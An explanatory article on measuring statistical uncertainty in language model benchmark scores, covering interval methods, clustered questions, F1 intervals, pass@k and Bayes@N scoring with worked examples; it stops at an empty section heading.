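# Statistical uncertainty and adaptive sample sizes in language model evaluation

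## What does a benchmark score estimate?

A language model benchmark is a set of questions and a rule for grading the answers. A model's score is its average grade, usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Developers and buyers use scores to compare models, follow progress and decide which model to deploy. But a score is an estimate, like a poll's percentage, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and most models choose their words partly at random. A model can therefore get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. The likely size of the error in a score can be calculated.

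Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. If both models are deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same question, every rerun yields the same scores. Their scores could still change on a new set of 100 questions of the same kind. If A can answer half of all such questions, the number it gets right in a random hundred has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 could easily result from the choice of questions. If the models' answers also vary randomly, even a rerun on the original questions can change both scores, perhaps enough to reverse their order.

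How much real scores change between reruns depends heavily on the benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues to resolve. Within each of twelve set-ups, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not eliminate the variation. One agent still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of a single 95-task configuration, though some of that spread comes from the grader, a language model that rewrites its criteria for every run. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, one more correct answer adds over 3 points,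 and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) shows scores varying by up to 15 points over 20 random seeds.

*Jais 3* (2026) reports less variation for a family of Arabic-centred models. The family's developers ran each model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results were within 1 point between runs. The most variable benchmarks tended to be small. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation across runs averaged 3.1 points.

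### The basic terms

A *question* is one item in a benchmark, and a *trial* is one answer a model gives to a question. An evaluator may run several trials per question and average their scores. The *standard error* of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the whole evaluation were repeated many times.

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. With enough questions, the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For model B, that is 52% plus or minus 10 points, or about 42% to 62%. The 95% describes the procedure, and any one interval either contains the true value or misses it. *Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value. It can fall below the stated 95%, and researchers check it by simulating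 evaluations with a true value they have set.

To compute a *credible interval*, the analyst chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown success rate before seeing the data, and combines it with the results to get the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing them. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Unlike a confidence interval, it lets the analyst say that the true value lies inside with 95% probability, given the model and the prior. With a prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, B's 52 correct answers give an interval from 42.3% to 61.6%, practically the same as before. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible ones. At this sample size, the mistake makes little practical difference. The next section covers the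 choice of formula, which matters more on smaller benchmarks.

### The two quantities behind one score

All these definitions refer to a "true value" and to "repetitions", and both terms are ambiguous. A repetition may use the same questions or new ones, and the score estimates a different quantity in each case.

The *fixed-benchmark mean* is the score a model would average on the benchmark's own questions over unlimited trials. The *population mean* is the score it would average on all questions of the kind the benchmark samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A model's average score on the benchmark estimates both, so people easily confuse them, but the uncertainty depends on which one is being estimated. The report points out that two models can differ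 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Whether to estimate the fixed-benchmark mean or the population mean depends on the decision the score will inform. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, uses the fixed-benchmark mean for reports of performance on a published benchmark, comparisons of two models on the same problems, and audits of a closed collection such as an item bank. The population mean is the target when the problems represent a wider range of tasks. Wang applies the fixed-benchmark mean much more narrowly, arguing that the fixed questions matter for their own sake only when the goal is to master a published list, as in a driving theory test, or to solve particular open problems. In all other cases, Wang holds, people care about an underlying ability, so the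 uncertainty must include the variation that comes from sampling the questions.

The two disagree about the most common case, in which two models are compared on one shared benchmark. The right choice depends on how the claim is worded. "B scores higher than A on SWE-bench Verified" is a claim about 500 particular issues, while "B is the better programmer" is a claim about issues that nobody has put in a benchmark yet. Most readers take the first claim to mean the second, so the population mean is the safer default when a publisher does not specify which is meant.

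Treating a benchmark score as an estimate of performance beyond the benchmark's own questions requires an assumption about where those questions came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that they are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, describes the benefit, which is that conclusions should carry over to a new benchmark whose questions have the same distribution of difficulty.

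Few benchmarks are built by random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was readily available. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting damage to models from optimization, acknowledges that its examples may be hand-picked but treats them as independent random draws. This is normal practice and hard to avoid, but the resulting interval for the population mean accounts only for chance variation in a random draw of questions, not for skewed selection. If a benchmark's builders preferred questions with short answers, the interval describes a population of questions with short answers.

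### Variation between questions and between trials

The difference between the two targets has an exact form. Following Miller, write the score of one trial on question $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the model's average on that question over unlimited trials, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the chance deviation of this one trial, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. For right-or-wrong grading, $x_i$ is simply the probability of a correct answer, and $\sigma_i^2 = x_i(1-x_i)$.

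Now give the question $K$ independent trials and average them. The average still centres on $x_i$, and the variance of its chance deviation falls to $\sigma_i^2/K$. Next, let the question itself be a random draw. By the law of total variance, the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. Here the conditional mean is $x$ and the conditional variance is $\sigma^2/K$, so one question's score has variance $\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]/K$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides this by $n$:

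$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]/K}{n} .$$

The square root is the standard error for the population mean. For the fixed-benchmark mean, the questions do not change between repetitions, so the $x_i$ do not vary and the first term is zero. This leaves $E[\sigma^2]/(nK)$, where the average is now over the benchmark's own questions.

If 100 questions have success probabilities $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, a case Miller also uses, the mean of $x$ is 1/2 and the mean of $x^2$ is 1/3. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$ and $E[\sigma^2] = 1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. With one trial per question, the estimate of the population mean has a variance of (1/12 + 1/6)/100 = 0.0025, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points. The other entries are calculated the same way.

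| Trials per question | Standard error for the population mean | Standard error for the fixed-benchmark mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 2.9 points | 0 |

Running ten times as many trials per question cuts the uncertainty about these 100 questions by more than two thirds, but the uncertainty about the population by only a little more than a third. More trials give a better estimate of how well the model does on the benchmark's questions, but no information about other questions. If the sampled questions happen to be easy, a thousand trials on each will give a very precise estimate of performance on easy questions. Only adding questions can reduce the remaining 2.9 points of uncertainty.

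Pooling all 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 different questions gives a standard error of 1.6 points. This is half the correct figure for the population mean and somewhat more than the correct figure for the fixed benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the same mistake on real data from 16 models, which each answered 99 programming problems five times. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

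In the evenly spread example, unlimited trials would narrow an interval for the population mean by 42%. The maximum reduction was smaller on the programming problems Zhou and colleagues studied, at 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that gained most. For about 80% of the problems, the models got the same result on all five runs, which left little trial-to-trial variation to average away. The study used one benchmark and a low temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures or more problems of middling difficulty would raise the maximum. Ye describes the extreme case, in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Every rerun then scores 50%, so the standard error for the fixed-benchmark mean is zero, but with 100 questions the standard error for the population mean is still 5.0 points.

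The spread across reruns therefore understates the total uncertainty, although Wang notes that some evaluations report nothing else. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 23.9% on the 500 issues, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The formula above gives a single run a standard error of 1.9 points for the population mean, so an error bar from reruns alone would be about a quarter too short. The choice of questions can matter much more than it did there. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a 37-question reasoning benchmark that places models on a scale of human performance, it contributed more uncertainty than the reruns did. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human scores, but the 95% confidence lower bound, with all sources of error included, was the 86th percentile.

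Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the trial term. In the earlier example of true-or-false questions, the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. The trial term vanishes, but $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 questions the standard error for the population mean is again 5.0 points, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it, whereas ten trials at the original temperature would reduce it to 3.2. The evaluator would also be measuring the model at a setting that its users may never choose.

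One trial per question isn't enough to separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated trials of the same question. With right-or-wrong grading, the two terms for one trial always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the population mean. A score of 50% could therefore come from a model that has an even chance on every question or from one that always gets the same half right. One trial per question is enough for an interval for the population mean, which needs only the sum, but an interval for the fixed-benchmark mean needs the trial term separately. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three trials per question sufficed to estimate that term. A later section discusses how many trials are worth running.

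### From bare numbers to error bars

For years, most evaluations reported scores without any measure of uncertainty. In 2024, Miller described a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers put the top result in bold, often without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Of the 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a later survey of the statistical remedies, still calls their adoption uneven.

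Miller proposed treating an evaluation as an experiment. Evaluators should report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and increase the standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. They should reduce the trial term by averaging several answers to each question or, where possible, by reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. They should compare two models question by question, and calculate beforehand whether the benchmark is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

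Miller illustrates the effect with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, and the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in several languages. The standard errors of those differences are 2.1 and 1.7 points. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, although Dreadnought wins two of the three benchmarks, both by wider margins.

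## How is an interval for one model's score computed?

Suppose a model answers each of $n$ questions once and gets $S$ of them right, for a score of $\hat p = S/n$. If the questions are independent random draws, every answer has the same chance $p$ of being correct, where $p$ is the population mean. $S$ then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Five common methods turn $S$ and $n$ into an interval for $p$. (For the fixed-benchmark mean their intervals are generally too wide.)

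With thousands of questions, the five methods give almost the same interval. Their intervals differ when the benchmark is small or the score is close to 0 or 100%. Many demanding benchmarks are small. Bowyer and colleagues cite MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and FrontierMath, with about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

### Five methods

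The *normal approximation* relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities with finite variance is approximately normally distributed. The standard deviation of $S/n$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Since $p$ is unknown, the analyst substitutes the observed score:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

Statisticians also call this the Wald interval. The substitution is its weak point. If the model gets every question right, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the interval has no width. The interval can also extend above 100%, as it does on any benchmark with at least 15 questions when the model gets one, two or three wrong.

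The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It consists of every candidate value $p$ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the candidate itself. Writing $z$ for 1.96, the condition is $(\hat p-p)^2 \le z^2p(1-p)/n$. Solving this quadratic for $p$ gives the limits

$$\frac{S+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}} .$$

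Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains that the centre of this interval is the score after adding about four imaginary answers, half of them right. For 18 correct out of 20, the centre is 19.92/23.84, or 83.6%. A rougher version, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds two right and two wrong answers and applies the normal formula. Anglin prefers it because it is simpler, though it can still extend above 100%.

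The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the value of $p$ at which $S$ or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which $S$ or fewer would. Its coverage is at least 95% for every $p$ and every $n$, and usually higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary. If all $n$ answers are correct, the lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$, the solution of $p^n = 0.025$. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, gives the corresponding upper limit for the rate of an event that never occurs in $n$ independent draws, $1-0.025^{1/n}$. For a model that passes 100 safety tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.6%.

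To make a *bootstrap* interval, the analyst draws $n$ results at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed ones and calculates their average. After this is repeated thousands of times, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The procedure works for almost any metric, but the resamples contain only observed outcomes, so if all 20 answers were correct, every resample scores 100% and the interval has zero width.

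The Bayesian method starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Multiplying it by the probability of the data, $p^S(1-p)^{n-S}$, gives the posterior Beta($1+S$, $1+n-S$), whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form the credible interval. The lower Clopper-Pearson limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta($S$, $n-S+1$) and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta($S+1$, $n-S$), so each lies slightly outside the corresponding Bayesian limit.

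| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 75.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Beta interval stops just short of 100% because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. An analyst who wants to allow for a perfect model can instead report the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior, which here runs from 86.7% to 100%.

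Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for models on a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain, in which the model types strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals extended beyond the possible range of scores, and others had zero width.

### How often the intervals contain the true score

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true scores uniformly between 0 and 1. For each score, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated these 80,000 simulated evaluations five times. Even at 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level at every size.

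If a test has three questions and models' true scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct answers are equally likely. The normal interval has zero width when the model gets 0 or 3 correct, so its coverage cannot exceed 50%.

The Beta method's success in this simulation proves little, because the simulation drew the true scores from the same uniform prior that the method assumes. Averaged over many such draws, a 95% credible interval must contain the true score 95% of the time, whatever the number of questions. A fair test needs true scores that don't come from that prior.

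Bowyer and colleagues ran several such tests. They drew true scores from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17% but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. The credible intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess soon shrank as the number of questions grew. They also fixed the true score at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 evaluations for each, with similar results.

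Arawjo (2026) ran an independent check in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulating evaluations at twelve fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of success rate and sample size. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated each model's score on the full benchmark as its true score.

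| Method | Fixed rates, 15 questions | Fixed rates, 100 questions | Worst single combination | Real results, 15 questions | Real results, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.7% | 81.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

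The average performance of the Bayesian interval therefore doesn't depend on drawing true scores from its prior, but its worst case does show a weakness. With ten questions, a model with a true success rate of 98% gets all ten right 82% of the time. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage is at most 18%. The Beta interval contains 98% after a perfect result, but after nine correct answers it ends at 97.7%, so its coverage is 82%. Wilson's interval for nine correct answers ends at 98.2%, which brings its coverage to 98%.

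Anglin found the same pattern at high scores. With 20 questions and a true rate of 95%, the normal and bootstrap intervals each contained the true rate in 66% of simulations. Wilson's lowest coverage in Anglin's tests was 89%, with 11 questions and the same true rate. Only Clopper-Pearson rules out coverage below the nominal level. In Arawjo's simulations its coverage never fell below 95.0%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

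Miller defends the normal approximation for any benchmark with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the metric or the sampling scheme is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation usually suffices when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute, no worse on large benchmarks and much better on small ones. They also object that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, because the number depends on the circumstances.

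The normal interval's coverage also depends on the true score. With 100 questions and a true score of 50%, coverage is about 94%. If the true score is 98%, the model gets all 100 questions right 13% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true score, so coverage cannot exceed 87%. The 92.5% figure is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. On Arawjo's real results, coverage at the same sample size was higher, at 94.9%. Bowyer and colleagues' advice is still right, since replacing the normal formula with Wilson's takes one line of code. Wilson is a sensible default for a single score, and Clopper-Pearson suits decisions for which coverage must never fall below the stated level. The Beta posterior is the natural choice for stating the probability that a model exceeds some threshold.

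### Questions that come in groups

All five methods assume that questions are independent, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests translate the same problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

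Miller adopts a remedy from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*. Write $s_{i,c}$ for the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ for the overall score. If the groups are independent draws,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, and the added term contains the products for pairs of questions in the same group. These products tend to be positive when the model gets questions in a group right or wrong together, and average about zero when it doesn't.

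Suppose a model answers 100 questions in 20 groups of five, getting ten groups entirely right and ten entirely wrong. The ordinary standard error is 5.0 points. Each group's deviations from the mean of 0.5 add up to plus or minus 2.5, so the clustered variance is 20 × 2.5² / 100² = 0.0125. The clustered standard error is therefore 11.2 points, the same as for 20 independent questions.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

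| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

An ordinary 95% interval on DROP is therefore less than a third of the correct width. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

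The size of the effect depends on how large the groups are and how similar the results within each group are. If every group has $B$ questions and the correlation between two results in the same group is $\rho$, grouping multiplies the variance by about $1+\rho(B-1)$. Given the average group sizes, Miller's ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5 on DROP, 0.3 on MGSM and 0.1 on RACE-H.

The clustered formula needs many groups, even if each group has many questions. If all the questions concern a single passage, their deviations from the average add up to zero, so the estimated standard error is zero. With a handful of passages, the estimate is erratic and tends to be too low. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage on small benchmarks.

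Their alternative is a *Beta-binomial* model. Each group $t$ has its own success rate $\theta_t$, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate $\theta$:

$$\theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big).$$

The number of correct answers among the group's $N_t$ questions is then binomial with rate $\theta_t$. The parameter $d$ controls how similar the groups are to each other. The correlation between results within a group is $1/(d+1)$, so the results are nearly independent when $d$ is large. The analyst draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors and weights each pair by the probability of the observed results under that pair. The analyst then resamples the values of $\theta$ according to these weights to get the posterior, and takes its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

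This was the only method Bowyer and colleagues compared that had the right coverage across sample sizes. Its coverage stayed close to the stated level when the true $\theta$ was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. But $d$ was still drawn from the prior used in the analysis, Gamma(1, 1), which strongly favours high correlation. A correlation of 0.1, about that of RACE-H, corresponds to a $d$ of 9, and under this prior the probability of a $d$ of 9 or more is about 1 in 8,000. An analyst should choose a broader prior for $d$ when the questions are weakly grouped.

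The model also assumes one value of $d$ for all groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examines a related model with a single variance for the differences between groups. This related model agrees with Miller's formula when the correlation is the same in every group. If some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, Miller's formula still estimates the correct variance, while the model uses an average. Mandujano Reyes also warns that software fitting such a model to weakly grouped right-or-wrong data can estimate the group variance as zero and so show no grouping. Miller's formula did not have this problem in simulations with 250 groups, where the clustered standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one.

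When there are few groups, the analyst can also use a non-Bayesian method that Anglin takes from survey statistics, although Bowyer and colleagues knew of none that was readily available. The analyst divides $n$ by $1+\rho(B-1)$ to get an effective sample size, multiplies that by $(1.96/t)^2$, and uses the result in place of $n$ in the Wilson formula. Here $t$ is the value corresponding to 1.96 in Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. Using $t$ allows for the poorly known variance between groups.

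For example, suppose a model scores 90% on 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, with a correlation of 0.3 within each passage. The effective sample size is 100/2.2 = 45.5, which the second step reduces to 39.9. Wilson's interval widens from 82.6%–94.5% to 76.9%–96.0%.

Anglin tested the adjustment by simulating a text classifier with a true success rate of 90%, about 30 texts from each author and a correlation of about 0.1. With 5 to 50 authors, Agresti-Coull intervals that ignored the grouping covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 authors, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and the second step raised it to 94.7%.

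### A metric that is not an average

Some benchmarks ask a model to find the relevant items in a collection, and a plain percentage correct would reward a model that flags nothing when relevant items are rare. Evaluators therefore often use the F1 score. Let TP be the number of relevant items the model flags, FP the number of irrelevant items it flags, and FN the number of relevant items it misses. *Precision* is TP/(TP + FP), *recall* is TP/(TP + FN), and F1 is their harmonic mean:

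$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}} .$$

The denominator of F1 depends on the model's answers, so F1 is not an average of per-item scores, and the central limit theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Suppose a model classifies 100 documents, with 8 true positives, 2 false positives, 2 false negatives and 88 true negatives. Its F1 is 16/20, or 80%.

The *delta method* extends the normal approximation by treating F1 as a straight-line function of the underlying proportions near their estimates. The standard error is then

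$$\sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}},$$

which is 9.8 points in the example and gives an interval from 60.8% to 99.2%. As with the normal interval for a percentage, it can run past 100%, and it has zero width when F1 is perfect.

*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) avoids both problems by converting F1 to a proportion. This proportion, $F^*$ = TP/(TP + FP + FN), is the share of true positives among all items that are relevant or flagged. Because $F_1 = 2F^*/(1+F^*)$ rises whenever $F^*$ does, the analyst can compute a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval for $F^*$ and convert its two ends to F1. In the example, $F^*$ is 8 out of 12. Its Wilson interval is 39.1% to 86.2%, which becomes 56.2% to 92.6% for F1. The interval is wide because only 12 of the 100 documents count toward F1.

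Bowyer and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. They add one to each of the four counts, draw 2,000 sets of probabilities from the resulting posterior, calculate F1 for each set and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The same method works for any metric that depends on the four counts. In their simulations, these intervals had almost exactly the stated coverage, while bootstrap intervals had less. Again, the simulations drew the true values from the prior used in the analysis. That prior is uniform over the four probabilities but not over F1, and the probability it assigns to an F1 above 80% is only one in nine. In the example, it lowers the interval to about 52% to 90%.

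Anglin tested intervals for F1 at fixed true values, with precision and recall each between 50% and 95% and one item in ten relevant. The ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items and often stayed below 95% with 100 to 300. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost every case.

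## How are repeated trials and graded answers scored?

The simplest score for repeated trials is avg@N, the share of correct answers when each question is run $N$ times. It estimates the probability that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. It suits tasks where an easy check can identify a correct answer, such as running a program against its tests. It also suits attacks, since an attacker needs only one success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) uses the same formula for the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts breaks through a model's safeguards.

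Average accuracy and pass@8 can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each question on every attempt. A's average accuracy and pass@8 are both 50%. B's average accuracy is 30%, but its pass@8 is $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. A is better for a user who takes the first answer, while B is better for a user who can run eight attempts and check them.

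### Why pass@k is noisy

If $c$ of the $N$ trials on a question are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k for that question is

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The standard estimate of pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, is one minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded trials that contain only failures. Any $k$ independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of success on one trial, so the estimate is right on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn against putting the observed success rate $\hat p$ into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ instead, because the result is too low on average. For example, with two trials and $p=1/2$, the true pass@2 is 75%. Zero, one and two successes occur with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% for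 these outcomes, which averages 62.5%, while the standard estimate gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%.

The example also shows the weakness of the standard estimate when $k$ is close to $N$. If $k=N$, a question scores 100% if the model succeeds at least once and 0% otherwise, so one success in eight counts as much as eight in eight. For a model with a 10% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, the standard error of pass@8 falls from 9.0 points with 8 trials per question to 3.9 points with 32.

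Average accuracy distinguishes models more reliably than pass@$k$ does with the same trials. If that model is compared with another that has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly, again with 8 trials per question, the expected gap in average accuracy is 10 points, or 3.1 times its standard error. The expected gap in pass@8 is larger, at 26 points, but only 2.3 times its standard error. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, calculates the worst-case error of the pass@$k$ estimate and recommends running at least $2k$ to $4k$ trials.

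### The Bayes@N method

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian score, Bayes@N, to replace both pass@k and the plain average. The score handles graded answers as well as right-or-wrong ones and comes with a formula for its uncertainty.

The method starts with a results matrix that has one row for each of $M$ questions and one column for each of $N$ trials (the $n$ and $K$ of the earlier formulas). Each entry is a category from 0 to $C$. For right-or-wrong grading, $C$ is 1. A grader who allows partial credit could use 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right and 2 for right. The evaluator gives each category $k$ a weight $w_k$, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 for these three categories.

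On question $\alpha$ the model has an unknown probability $\pi_{\alpha k}$ of giving an answer in category $k$. The quantity to estimate is the weighted average over the benchmark,

$$\bar\pi=\frac1M\sum_{\alpha=1}^{M}\sum_{k=0}^{C}w_k\,\pi_{\alpha k}.$$

This is the fixed-benchmark mean, so the uncertainty that Bayes@N reports leaves out the variation from the choice of questions.

Each question gets its own prior, a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1, which treats all combinations of category probabilities as equally likely. Updating it takes only counting. If $n_{\alpha k}$ of the answers to question $\alpha$ fall in category $k$, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\nu_{\alpha k}=1+n_{\alpha k}$, as if the model had already given one imaginary answer in every category. The parameters for each question add up to $T=1+C+N$. The posterior mean for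 one question is

$$m_\alpha=\sum_k w_k\frac{\nu_{\alpha k}}{T},$$

and the score and its variance are

$$\mu=\frac1M\sum_\alpha m_\alpha,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{M^2(T+1)}\sum_\alpha\Big(\sum_k w_k^2\frac{\nu_{\alpha k}}{T}-m_\alpha^2\Big).$$

These formulas are exact for any number of questions and trials. With many questions the posterior is close to normal, so $\mu\pm1.96\,\sigma$ is a 95% credible interval.

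If a model answers one question four times and gets one answer wrong, one partly right and two right, the parameters are 2, 2 and 3, and $T$ is 7. The posterior mean is (2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/7, or 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points. The plain average of the four grades is 62.5%. The posterior mean is lower because it includes the three imaginary answers, which average 50%.

A rubric with more categories has a stronger prior, because each extra category adds an imaginary answer to every question. One of the twelve rubrics that Hariri and colleagues define has five categories, with these suggested weights: invalid (0), wrong without a boxed final answer (0), wrong with one (1), correct without one (2), and correct with one (3). With four trials per question, this rubric gives each question five imaginary answers and four real ones.

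The weights also change what the score means. Under that rubric, a wrong answer in a box earns a third as much credit as a perfect one. When Hariri and colleagues scored models with various rubrics, the top model stayed the same but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at high reasoning effort, overtook OpenThinker2-32B when the rubric took the model's confidence into account. The interval shows how precisely the evaluator has measured the chosen score, but it can't correct a biased grader or a badly chosen weight.

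### The pull toward 50%

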